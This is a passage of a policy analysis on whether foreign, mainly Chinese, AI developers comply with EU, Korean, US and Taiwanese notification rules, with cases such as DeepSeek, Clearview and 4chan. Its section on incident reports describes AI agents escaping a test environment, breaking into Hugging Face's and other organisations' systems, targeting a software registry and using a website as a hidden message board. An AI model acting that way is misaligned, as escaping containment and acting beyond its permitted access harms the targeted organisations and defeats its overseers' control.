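The order of events may also have mattered. DeepSeek sent its denial to Italy before any regulator had acted against it, and by the time the Korean questions arrived, it had seen Italy respond with a ban. Christakis and Raj note that DeepSeek reportedly had fewer than 200 employees when R1 came out, and it received inquiries from about a dozen countries within weeks. The denial may have been a hurried answer from a company without a compliance department, in which case it tells us little about DeepSeek's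 considered view of EU law.

### What the growth figures measure

The regulators' actions did not stop DeepSeek from growing. Downloads of its models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, rose by 960% in the nine months after R1's release, according to an American government evaluation that Christakis and Raj cite. They also report Microsoft's estimates that DeepSeek's market share is 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba, 43% in Russia and 18% in Ethiopia, but low in North America and Europe.

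The 960% increase is in downloads of model files, not in people using the chatbot, and one company can download a model once and serve thousands of customers with it. The European data protection cases mainly concerned DeepSeek's own app and website, so they would not have reduced downloads much even if every regulator had succeeded. The increase is therefore poor evidence of whether the regulators were effective.

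The market shares are more relevant, but they come from a competitor and have several possible explanations. DeepSeek faces less competition in Russia, Belarus and Cuba, where American services are restricted or unavailable. In Europe, people can easily use ChatGPT or other rivals, so DeepSeek might have remained small there even without bans. Christakis and Raj conclude that regulation at least partly slowed DeepSeek's adoption in the West. This is plausible, but the effect of regulation can't be measured separately from that of government security bans and companies' own restrictions.

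The figures show that DeepSeek could grow quickly without Europe. A company that can do this has less to lose when a European regulator threatens to exclude it.

### The Brussels effect

Many European officials have expected foreign companies to accept EU rules because the companies need European customers. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect in a 2012 article and developed the argument in a 2020 book.

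In her account, the EU can regulate companies around the world without persuading their governments or sending inspectors abroad. It has about 450 million mostly prosperous consumers, whom few large companies want to give up. It also has the expertise to write strict rules and the will to enforce them. A company cannot escape these rules by moving its headquarters, because they depend on where its consumers live. If making a separate European version costs more than selling one version everywhere, the company will apply the European standard worldwide.

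At its strongest, the argument implies that a company's views on jurisdiction hardly affect whether it complies. A company might think that Brussels has no right to regulate it and comply anyway to keep its customers. It would then deny the regulator's authority only until the regulator threatened its market access. OpenAI's quick cooperation after Italy's Garante blocked ChatGPT in 2023 fits this well.

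Christakis and Raj argue that DeepSeek tested the assumptions behind the Brussels effect and "found them wanting". Its conduct in Italy supports their argument, since losing access did not make it satisfy the Garante. However, DeepSeek did name an EU representative, rewrite its privacy policy for Europeans and settle with the AGCM. It evidently valued access to Europe enough to make easy concessions, but perhaps not enough to change where it stored data.

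The evidence is worse for the claim that companies will apply European rules everywhere. DeepSeek wrote one privacy supplement for Europe and another for South Korea, and promised terms in Italian to visitors with Italian internet addresses. A chatbot company can vary these documents by country at little cost. Bradford's theory allows for this, because she expects companies to apply European rules worldwide only where dividing a product is difficult or expensive.

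DeepSeek also differs from the companies that the Brussels effect describes best. It offered its chatbot for free and told the AGCM that it ran no advertising campaigns in Italy, so it had little revenue there to lose. A developer that sells subscriptions and business contracts across Europe would have much more to lose. The case therefore shows a limit of the Brussels effect but does not refute it. Companies will comply to keep access to the European market only as far as that access is worth the cost of compliance.

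### Clearview AI

Clearview had even less to lose in Europe. It collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sells police a tool for searching them. European regulators objected that it had gathered Europeans' photographs without a legal basis. Italy fined it €20 million in 2022, according to datenschutz notizen's *Italian Data Protection Authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market*, and ordered it to delete the data and name an EU representative. Greece and France each fined it the same amount that year, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024.

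Clearview replied that it had no offices or customers in the EU and did nothing there that would make the GDPR apply. But the regulation also covers companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU, and the regulators held that keeping a searchable database of their faces counted as monitoring. Clearview did not file an objection with the Dutch authority and called the fine unenforceable.

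So far Clearview seems to have been right about enforcement. The Dutch authority said in 2024 that earlier fines had not changed the company's conduct and that it would examine whether it could hold the directors personally liable. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers, arguing that regulators had found no way to enforce their fines and bans. Authorities can more easily act against a manager who might want to travel to Europe than against a company with no assets there.

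In Britain, by contrast, Clearview argued its case in court. The data protection regulator fined it about £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine the following year because Clearview's customers were foreign police and security agencies, whose activities the tribunal considered outside the law's scope. A higher tribunal rejected that reasoning in October 2025 and sent the case back. Denying jurisdiction can be a serious legal argument, and a company that appeals at least accepts that the country's courts may decide the question.

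### 4chan and Ofcom

The dispute between 4chan and Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, began with a notification duty. The Online Safety Act requires platforms with a significant number of British users to assess the risk that those users will encounter illegal content. In 2025 Ofcom asked 4chan for a copy of its assessment and for information about its worldwide revenue, but received neither.

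In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 for failing to respond, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days. The total penalty could reach £26,000, compared with the Act's maximum of £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The company's lawyer had already said it would not pay.

4chan argues that it is an American company with no operations in Britain and that the US Constitution protects what its users publish. In August 2025, it and another forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington. They asked the court to declare that Ofcom's demands had no force in the United States. Even without such a ruling, 4chan was fairly safe from having to pay as long as it kept its money out of Britain, because American courts usually refuse to collect foreign fines.

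Ofcom can also ask a British court to order payment companies and advertisers to stop serving a site, or to order internet providers to block it. If the site depends on British users or companies, these measures could hurt it more than a fine it never pays.

American officials had also begun to criticise the British law. In August 2025 the chair of the Federal Trade Commission warned technology companies that they might break American law if they weakened Americans' privacy or free speech to satisfy foreign rules, and named the Online Safety Act. The warning fell well short of ordering companies to ignore Ofcom, but it brought the dispute closer to a contested rule. A company is more likely to keep denying a regulator's authority if its own government shares some of its objections.

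### When a denial lasts

DeepSeek and Clearview responded differently largely because complying would have required much more of Clearview. DeepSeek could name a representative or add a warning without changing its main product. Clearview would have had to remove Europeans from a database that is more valuable the more faces it contains, in return for access to a market where it had no customers.

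4chan refused to send Ofcom a document, though doing so would have cost little. Replying would have made it harder to deny Ofcom's authority when the regulator made further demands, such as removing content or checking users' ages. Transnistrian companies faced further demands of this kind when Moldova added customs duties to what had been a light registration requirement. An AI developer may resist registering, even if it has nothing to hide, because it expects registration to lead to restrictions on its models.

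A regulator cannot tell from a company's first letter which kind of denial it has received. On 30 January 2025 DeepSeek looked much like Clearview, but by the end of May it had representatives in both South Korea and the EU. A company's behaviour is better evidence once a regulator has given it a specific order and a way to regain or keep its users. DeepSeek named a representative within a week of Greece's order to do so, but a few weeks later it did not meet Berlin's demand about data in China.

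## Notification rules that reach foreign frontier developers

The regulators that DeepSeek, Clearview and 4chan resisted were applying laws on privacy, consumer protection and online safety. The EU, California, New York and South Korea now have laws written for AI developers, and all four require some foreign developers to file information. The largest American developers have mostly cooperated with the EU. Much less is known about Chinese developers, partly because most filings are confidential. Taiwan's AI law requires no filing, so no frontier developer has had to decide whether to file under it with an unrecognised authority.

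### What the EU requires

According to European Commission guidance, the EU's AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Offering a model for free can count as placing it on the market, which makes it harder to use the argument DeepSeek made to Italy in 2025.

Every such developer must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Unless it releases the model under a qualifying open-source licence, it must also keep technical documents for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

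Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Under Article 51, the Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning that it will, so a developer can owe a notification before it finishes training. The developer may argue in the same notification that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. This resembles a without-prejudice filing, though the reservation concerns the model and not the EU's authority. If the developer does not notify the Commission, the Commission can classify the model on its own initiative.

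DeepSeek's V3, the model underlying R1, appears to fall below the threshold. Training compute is commonly estimated as roughly six times the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word), multiplied by the number of tokens in its training data. DeepSeek reported that V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. Zhang (2026), in *欧盟的“有条件需要”*, a Chinese legal commentary, equates the threshold with models of about 70 billion parameters or more, but a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens would use only 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Newer Chinese models may well exceed the threshold, though outsiders often lack the figures to check.

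Under Article 54, a developer based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places a model on the market. The representative checks that the technical documents exist, keeps copies for ten years and responds to the AI Office's requests. If it has reason to believe the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. The law firm Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) describes the role as going beyond "simply acting as a mailbox". A developer that releases open weights under a free licence needs no representative unless the model has systemic risk. On the estimate above, DeepSeek would not have needed one for V3 if its licence qualified.

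Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to fifteen days for the first report, depending on the harm.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

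### California, New York, South Korea and Taiwan

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting their affiliates, must also publish a safety framework and send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The law does not exempt developers based abroad, and it does not require them to appoint a local representative.

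New York's RAISE Act uses similar thresholds. Large developers have had to register with the state since November 2026, and the Act's other duties begin on 1 January 2027. To register, they tell a new office in the Department of Financial Services who owns the company and whom to contact.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, applies to conduct abroad that affects Korean users. A foreign company without a Korean office must name a domestic representative if it meets any of several size thresholds, such as a million average daily users in Korea or 10 billion won (about $7 million) in annual revenue from AI services. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations may have to send the science ministry the results of their safety measures. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

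| Jurisdiction | Main filings | Deadline for incident reports | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Notice of a systemic-risk model, representative, incident reports | Without undue delay | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California | Risk summaries, incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York | Registration, incident reports from January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
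| South Korea | Domestic representative, results of safety measures | None fixed | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| Taiwan | None | None | None |

Taiwan's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, sets out principles and assigns tasks to government agencies. It does not require developers to register, name a representative or report incidents, and it contains no fines. Ministries could add such duties later under other laws, as Taiwan did for advertising platforms. For now, a Chinese AI developer does not breach the Act by failing to notify Taiwan's government.

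China recognises the United States, so the California and New York laws raise no question of recognition for Chinese developers. But the US government opposes some state AI laws, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. This gives any developer a reason to wait before filing.

### Who signed the EU's code

The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and France's Mistral, according to the Arabic news site Arab48 (2026). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The first list of signatories, published in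 August 2025, included none of the main Chinese developers.

A developer can refuse the code without breaking the law, because it may show in other ways that it meets its duties. It may also have ordinary legal reasons to refuse. Slaughter and May note that the code seems to go further than the Act in many areas, yet following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. They expect companies that refuse to face more risk only if they cannot defend their own approach.

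xAI rejected the code's transparency and copyright chapters but still published the training-data summary that the Act requires for its Grok model. Zhang lists Meta among about 190 organisations that signed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content. Meta's objection therefore seems to have been to the terms of the first code and not to the EU's right to regulate the company.

Zhang reports that none of China's large-model developers signed the labelling code either, and names only one Chinese-funded signatory, the computer maker Lenovo. Lenovo's signature makes it unlikely that Beijing has a general ban on signing European codes. But Lenovo sells computers across Europe and has much more business there to protect than a company that gives its models away.

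### Missing training-data summaries

The training-data summary is the best available measure of compliance because developers must publish it. Five days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin counted the summaries it could find. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), it reports only one from a Chinese developer, MiniMax, and none from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi or Huawei, all of which had recently released models.

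Some of the missing summaries may not be late, because developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Dublin group left such models out of its count of 20, but it called that count preliminary. It also struggled to find existing summaries, including those of Google, Anthropic and Mistral, so it may have missed others. Still, a search that found 39 summaries would probably have found more than one from China if Chinese developers had been publishing them at the same rate as American developers.

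The open-weights exception does not cover the summary, so it does not explain the gap. A Chinese developer could argue that it never placed its model on the EU market, but that argument is hard to make if Europeans can freely download the model. The developer may also have overlooked the duty, as DeepSeek said it had overlooked Korean law in 2025.

The summaries that developers did publish were often thin, so a developer can accept the EU's authority and file on time but still tell the public very little. The Dublin group graded the summaries using a framework that Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) describe, and most got a C for transparency and between C-minus and D for usefulness. The official template asks which websites the developer collected data from, but no developer named them. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna and none for GPT-5.6 Sol, which may be lawful if one model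 is based on the other.

### The requests of August 2026

In late August the Commission used its new powers for the first time and sent formal requests for information to AI developers. It almost certainly sent them on 24 August, the date given in Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A law firm's briefing on Mondaq gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had acted that week.

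The number of recipients is also uncertain. According to Euractiv and the Mondaq briefing, more than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data, in addition to those asked about safety. But The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) gives more than 30 as the Commission's figure for all the requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, later spoke of about 10 companies asked about safety and about 20 about copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Her figures fit a total of about 30, so the Commission probably pursued closer to 20 companies over missing summaries.

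The safety questions concerned how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. The copyright questions went to companies that had not published a summary or had not answered the Commission's informal enquiries. The Commission has not said which companies did not answer.

Receiving a request is not evidence of a violation. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers got no safety questions because the Commission was already in close contact with them. She later confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies.

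According to Arab48, the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies by 11 October. If so, nearly all the recipients answered, including at least some of the Chinese ones. This would be the best evidence so far that Chinese developers respond to a formal demand under a foreign AI law. It would also match DeepSeek's quick response to Greece's order in 2025. But a reply can contain very little, as DeepSeek's first answer to Italy did. The Commission has not published the answers or the names of the Chinese companies.

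It is also unclear how much pressure the companies were under. Mätzler notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, a company that ignores the first request gets a second and risks a fine only after that, whereas the Mondaq briefing warns of fines for ignoring any request. Both may be correct if the Act allows an immediate fine but the Commission prefers to escalate gradually. A company that wanted to test the Commission could probably have ignored the first letter without much risk.

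### Incident reports from OpenAI and Anthropic

The clearest examples of frontier developers notifying a foreign authority come from two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* reports that the European Commission confirmed on 23 July that OpenAI had notified it. A week later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that, according to a Commission official, both companies told the Commission about the incidents before making them public.

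Both companies reported their incidents before the Commission could fine them, so fear of an immediate penalty does not explain their reports. They had signed the code, wanted to keep selling in Europe and were about to announce the incidents anyway. Telling the Commission first had little downside for them and meant it did not learn the news from the press.

OpenAI has not reported every incident. In September, outside researchers said its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that, according to the Commission, OpenAI had filed no formal incident report about the RubyGems activity. OpenAI also had not reported a case in which its agents used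 a German-language website as a message board.

It is unclear whether OpenAI broke a duty here, because the Act is vague about how serious an incident must be to require a report. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly. If the agents caused no serious harm, OpenAI may have had nothing to report. The omission looks more like a dispute over wording than a rejection of the EU's authority, especially since OpenAI was in contact with the AI Office about RubyGems.

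OpenAI and Anthropic may also have had a jurisdictional defence. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that lawyers and legislators were unsure how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a contained test. Some experts think the Act did not cover these incidents, while a Commission official argued that it can apply if an escaped model affects the EU market, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack but that future incidents might fall outside the duty. Article 52 gives the official's broader reading some support, since it can require notice of a model still in training.

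OpenAI notified the Commission without waiting for lawyers to settle this, which is some evidence that a developer with a large European business will file even when it could plausibly deny jurisdiction. The first reports did not satisfy the Commission, which by November had asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

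Giving regulators access to a model has proved harder than telling them about an incident. In July, Anthropic was still negotiating with the Commission over how the Commission could test its Mythos model, although Anthropic had already let the EU's cybersecurity agency examine the model.

### Filings the public cannot see

The European Commission says developers notify it of systemic-risk models through EU SEND, a confidential platform. No notification from a Chinese developer is public, but one could have been filed confidentially. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, but the list can include models the Commission classified itself, so the developer of a listed model may not have filed a notification.

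Representatives are equally hard to trace, because Article 54 does not require the developer to publish the appointment. Mätzler says his firm, Prighter, represents general-purpose AI developers under the Act, but he does not name them in his article. DeepSeek chose Prighter as its data protection representative and might have extended that contract to the AI Act, but nothing public confirms this, and DeepSeek may not have needed to extend it.

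There is no well-documented case yet of a Chinese developer registering in New York or naming a representative under South Korea's AI law. This is weak evidence of non-compliance, because New York's registration requirement is only weeks old and the revenue test may exclude smaller developers such as DeepSeek, though probably not Alibaba or Tencent. DeepSeek named a Korean representative in 2025, but under privacy law. California keeps incident reports out of its public records, and the annual summaries it plans to publish from 2027 will be anonymous.

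| What outsiders can observe | What it shows about compliance |
|---|---|
| A developer has not signed the code | No breach, because the code is voluntary |
| No public notice or named representative | Nothing either way, because both can stay confidential |
| No training-data summary for a model released after August 2025 | A probable breach, if the model is on the EU market |
| No formal report of a known incident | A breach only if the incident was serious enough and the Act covers it |
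| No reply to a formal request | Would be clear evidence of refusal, but the Commission has not named any such company |

Uuk's newsletter describes an open letter in which civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers point out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. Without such checks, the Commission can establish that a developer filed, but it may not know whether the developer left something out.

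### Pressure from Washington

The US government has objected to European technology rules more loudly than China has, but mostly to rules on online platforms. In February 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital taxes and regulations burden American companies, and the White House said the EU's Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act would face scrutiny. In August he threatened tariffs again, along with limits on chip exports. In December the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner closely associated with the Digital Services Act, from entering the United States.

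These measures pressured governments and officials but did not forbid American companies to comply. The Federal Trade Commission's warning of August 2025 came closer to doing so because it addressed companies directly, but it did not mention incident reports to the AI Office. The AI Act's notification duties are therefore not yet contested rules of the kind Japanese airlines faced in 2013.

American developers have continued to comply with the Act despite the pressure. Anthropic decided to mark AI-generated text worldwide and explicitly linked this to the Act, though Slaughter and May suggest that a separate version for Europe might have cost too much.

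The US government can also restrict the models themselves. Zhang reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, briefly taking its Fable 5 model offline worldwide, before withdrawing the controls. If the government restored such controls, a developer might have to check whether the technical documents the AI Office wants also need an export licence. A registration form or a short incident report would be much less likely to raise that problem.

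The political pressure may ease. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and the EU has since renewed its push for global AI rules, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. But the president still controls most tariff threats and visa bans, so the election does not remove the risk for a developer that files in Brussels.

### Pressure from Beijing

The Chinese government has not publicly told the country's AI developers to refuse European notification duties, but it could stop some filings through its rules on foreign jurisdiction and data disclosure, and through its controls on technology exports. Since 2020, China's list of restricted exports has included some AI technologies, such as certain speech and recommendation systems, which companies may not send abroad without a licence.

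Zhang suggests that export controls may be the deeper reason Chinese developers stayed out of the labelling code. In Zhang's account, signing the code and promoting open weights in Europe might prompt Beijing to restrict exports of advanced models, while staying out brings closer scrutiny in Europe and a loss of influence over the rules. This is plausible, but Zhang presents it only as a possibility and cites no developer or official who confirms it. Signing a labelling code does not involve exporting a model, and Chinese developers were already publishing their weights for anyone to download. The cost of compliance and the low revenue from free models could explain their absence equally well.

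The pressure to comply could differ considerably among Chinese developers. Zhang reports that Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its industrial software. Customers like Siemens need documents from the model's developer, and the AI Act lets companies that build on a model complain to the AI Office if the developer breaks the rules. Alibaba therefore has European customers who can ask it to comply, and it could lose contracts if the Commission restricted its models. A developer whose European users only download its weights has no such customers.

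## How a dual-track filing arrangement for AI developers could work

No government is known to have built a dual-track arrangement for AI notifications, so any design is inferred from precedents in trade, aviation and online platforms. A hypothetical case makes the options easier to compare.

Suppose a developer in Hangzhou sells chatbot subscriptions to users in Taiwan. Taiwan's AI Basic Act requires no filings, but in this example Taiwan has added rules requiring foreign developers to name a local representative and report serious incidents within 72 hours, the deadline New York has chosen. One Monday, an update causes the chatbot to recommend dangerous doses of a common painkiller, but only when people write in the traditional characters used in Taiwan. Engineers in Hangzhou notice the fault that afternoon.

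Beijing gains nothing by keeping this warning from people in Taiwan, but it might still object if a mainland company sent an official form to a Taiwanese ministry. The developer therefore needs a way to get the facts to Taipei without sending that form itself.

### A Singapore affiliate or a Taipei law firm

If the developer has an affiliate in Singapore that signs the contracts with users in Taiwan, the affiliate can file in its own name, as TikTok's Singapore company did under Taiwan's fraud law. Taiwan's authorities could then receive a complete report if the developer's headquarters in Hangzhou chose to release one.

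The affiliate may not understand the model well enough to write that report. Its staff might handle billing and complaints, while the people who trained the model work in Hangzhou. If the service for Taiwan runs on servers in Singapore, the affiliate can count the affected users and copy the faulty answers without asking for anything stored on the mainland. But only the staff in Hangzhou can explain why the update went wrong. The affiliate would probably miss the 72-hour deadline unless its parent had agreed beforehand which facts the affiliate could release without asking.

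Either Taipei or Beijing can stop the filing. Taipei can refuse to approve the representative, and its review of TikTok's application took more than five months. Beijing can pressure the parent company, since everyone involved knows who owns the affiliate.

A law firm in Taipei could act as the representative instead. Within hours, it would forward whatever the developer wrote to the ministry and the ministry's questions to the developer. But the firm would know nothing about the model, and a careful lawyer would remove any sentence that might later support a lawsuit. The firm could also resign if it began to doubt what its client was telling the ministry.

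Hiring a law firm gives Taipei someone to summon, but it hardly changes the developer's risk at home, because the register still lists a Hangzhou company as the client. The developer could reduce that risk by having the Singapore affiliate hire the firm. The register would then show a Singapore company with a Taiwanese lawyer.

### A foundation or a technical body

The Straits Exchange Foundation already carries Taipei's letters to mainland companies, and a company could reply through it. But the foundation acts for Taiwan's government, so Beijing might regard a letter to it as a letter to Taipei. The mainland has a counterpart, the Association for Relations Across the Taiwan Straits, but Beijing suspended regular contact between the two bodies in 2016.

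The foundation is also slow. Taipei gave Xiaohongshu's operator 20 days to answer its first letter, almost seven times as long as the Hangzhou developer would have. The foundation would be more useful before any incident, when the two sides could take months to agree on the wording of a form and the address companies should send it to.

A neutral technical body, such as a university centre or an association of security teams, could collect warnings from developers and send them to all its subscribers. The government in Taipei would receive the warnings as one of many subscribers. The Turkish Cypriot Chamber of Commerce is a similar go-between for exporters in Cyprus.

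Such a body could be faster than the foundation if it forwarded warnings automatically. But a warning written for subscribers everywhere would probably leave out what Taipei most needs to know, such as how many people in Taiwan saw the bad advice. Taipei could not compel the developer to answer further questions, and it would still have no representative. The arrangement could end if Beijing told Chinese companies not to take part or if the body's funders withdrew their money.

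### Reports from cloud hosts

All of these routes need the developer's cooperation. But a cloud host, the company that rents out the servers on which a model trains or runs, could report to an authority even if the developer did not.

In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control office, proposed a duty of this kind in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The draft rule covered foreign customers who used American cloud services to train large models that might help with cyberattacks. A cloud provider that knew of such a deal would have had 15 days to report the customer's name, address and ultimate owner. The report would also have included information about the training run, according to a summary published by JD Supra.

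The draft also covered foreign companies that resell American cloud services. A reseller would have had 15 days to report to the American host, which would have had to pass the report to the department within 30 days of the deal. Hosts would have had to monitor customers after signing a contract, because a deal could become reportable if a model turned out to be more capable than planned. The draft left the technical definition of a reportable model to later rules.

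The Hangzhou developer's case shows how little these reports would have contained. If Taipei had copied the rule, a host could have told it who owned the developer and that a large training run had taken place. Taipei would have learned nothing about painkillers, because the duty covered training, not what a model did afterwards. The 15-day deadline was also five times as long as 72 hours.

The proposal rested on a January 2021 executive order on checking the identity of foreign cloud customers and an October 2023 order on training reports. President Trump revoked the October 2023 order on 20 January 2025, according to *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025). A further order that month, printed in the Federal Register (2025), required agencies to suspend, revise or rescind actions under the revoked order that conflicted with the new policy. The training reports therefore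 lost their legal basis. The identity checks did not, but there is no sign that the department finalised the proposal or formally withdrew it.

### Washington turns to licences

A US rule restricting remote access to computing power, announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers of advanced chips need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is the computing power of roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips.

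Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this rule also covers affiliates whose ultimate parent is in China, so it applies to the Hangzhou developer's Singapore affiliate. The affiliate could perhaps stay below the chip threshold if it served only Taiwan, but it might exceed the threshold if the same data centre also served the developer's other markets.

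The rule produces some of the information that the 2024 proposal sought. Chip suppliers should obtain records showing whether a data centre's customers have Chinese owners, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If a data centre refuses to provide them, the refusal is a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before going ahead. These records help Washington control who uses its chips, but they do not describe what a model has done, and the rule does not provide for sending them to Taipei.

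The rule could also make cloud reports less useful. A Chinese developer that can no longer rent enough American chips abroad may move to a Chinese host. That host would be no more willing than the developer to write to Taipei. Developers that rented such chips have another reason for caution. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier official guidance that providing computing capacity fell outside export controls. The bureau now claims that supplying chips for Chinese companies to use remotely has been unlawful since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Such a developer might therefore fear that an incident report naming its data centre would reach Washington and expose its host or supplier to a penalty.

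Taipei could write its own rule for hosts with data centres in Taiwan. The rule would work best for AI agents that attack other computers, because a host can see unusual network traffic and might notice it before the developer does. Hosts do not normally read chatbot conversations, so they would be unlikely to discover bad medical advice.

| Route | What reaches Taipei | Who can stop it | What is lost |
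|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore affiliate | Whatever Hangzhou releases, in the affiliate's name | Beijing, through the parent; Taipei, by refusing approval | Time spent consulting engineers in Hangzhou |
| Taipei law firm | The developer's text and an address for questions | Beijing, Taipei or the firm | Details that lawyers remove |
| Straits Exchange Foundation | A formal letter | Either government | Days or weeks |
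| Technical body | A standard warning | Beijing, the body's members or its funders | Facts specific to Taiwan, and any power to demand answers |
| Cloud host | The customer's identity and use of computing power | The host or its home government; the developer, by changing hosts | Most of what the model did |

### When filing is worth the risk

A developer that cares only about money should file if the expected loss from silence exceeds the cost of filing plus the expected punishment at home. An expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its chance of happening:

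chance of a block × revenue at stake > cost of filing + chance of punishment × size of punishment

All the numbers in this example are invented. The Hangzhou developer earns $20 million a year in Taiwan and sees a 0.6 chance that Taipei will block its service if it doesn't file, so not filing has an expected cost of $12 million a year. Filing costs $1 million in lawyers and staff. The company would also lose $200 million in contracts and licences at home if Beijing punished it for filing.

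| Invented case | Expected cost of silence | Expected cost of filing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct filing, 0.2 chance of punishment | $12 million | $1 million + $40 million = $41 million | Stay silent |
| Filing through the affiliate, 0.02 chance | $12 million | $1 million + $4 million = $5 million | File |
| Open weights with $2 million of revenue, filing through the affiliate | $1.2 million | $5 million | Stay silent |

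The developer would file only if it put the chance of punishment below 5.5%, the point at which both choices cost $12 million. For a developer that releases open weights, the limit falls to 0.1%. It earns little in Taiwan because anyone there can download the model and run it without paying, so it would lose little from a block.

On these numbers, stronger threats would not persuade the developer to file directly with Taipei. Even if a block were certain, not filing would cost the developer only $20 million, less than half the cost of filing directly. Taipei would do better to offer a route that Beijing is likely to tolerate. It could also make approval more predictable. If the developer expects to pay the $5 million whether or not Taipei accepts its representative, filing is worthwhile only if the developer thinks the chance of acceptance is above about 42%.

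The affiliate's 0.02 is the most important number and the hardest to estimate. TikTok's case somewhat supports a low figure, but ByteDance may have more influence in Beijing than a smaller developer. If Beijing treated a filing from Singapore exactly like one from Hangzhou, the chance would return to 0.2 and the developer would not file.

The rule leaves out several factors. Lost revenue overstates the loss from a block, because the company would also save the cost of serving those users. A punishment that might bankrupt the company would matter more to it than the expected cost suggests. The developer might also want to warn people simply because they could be hurt. Its insurers could still forbid a filing that is worthwhile under the rule, as marine insurers did with Iran's permits.

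### What a filing could contain

Contact details should be easy to agree on, since most are already public and the affiliate would give an address in Singapore. The main obstacle is the name of the recipient, which the form could avoid by referring to an "incident desk" and to "the place where the service is offered". Australian law on foreign companies uses similarly neutral wording.

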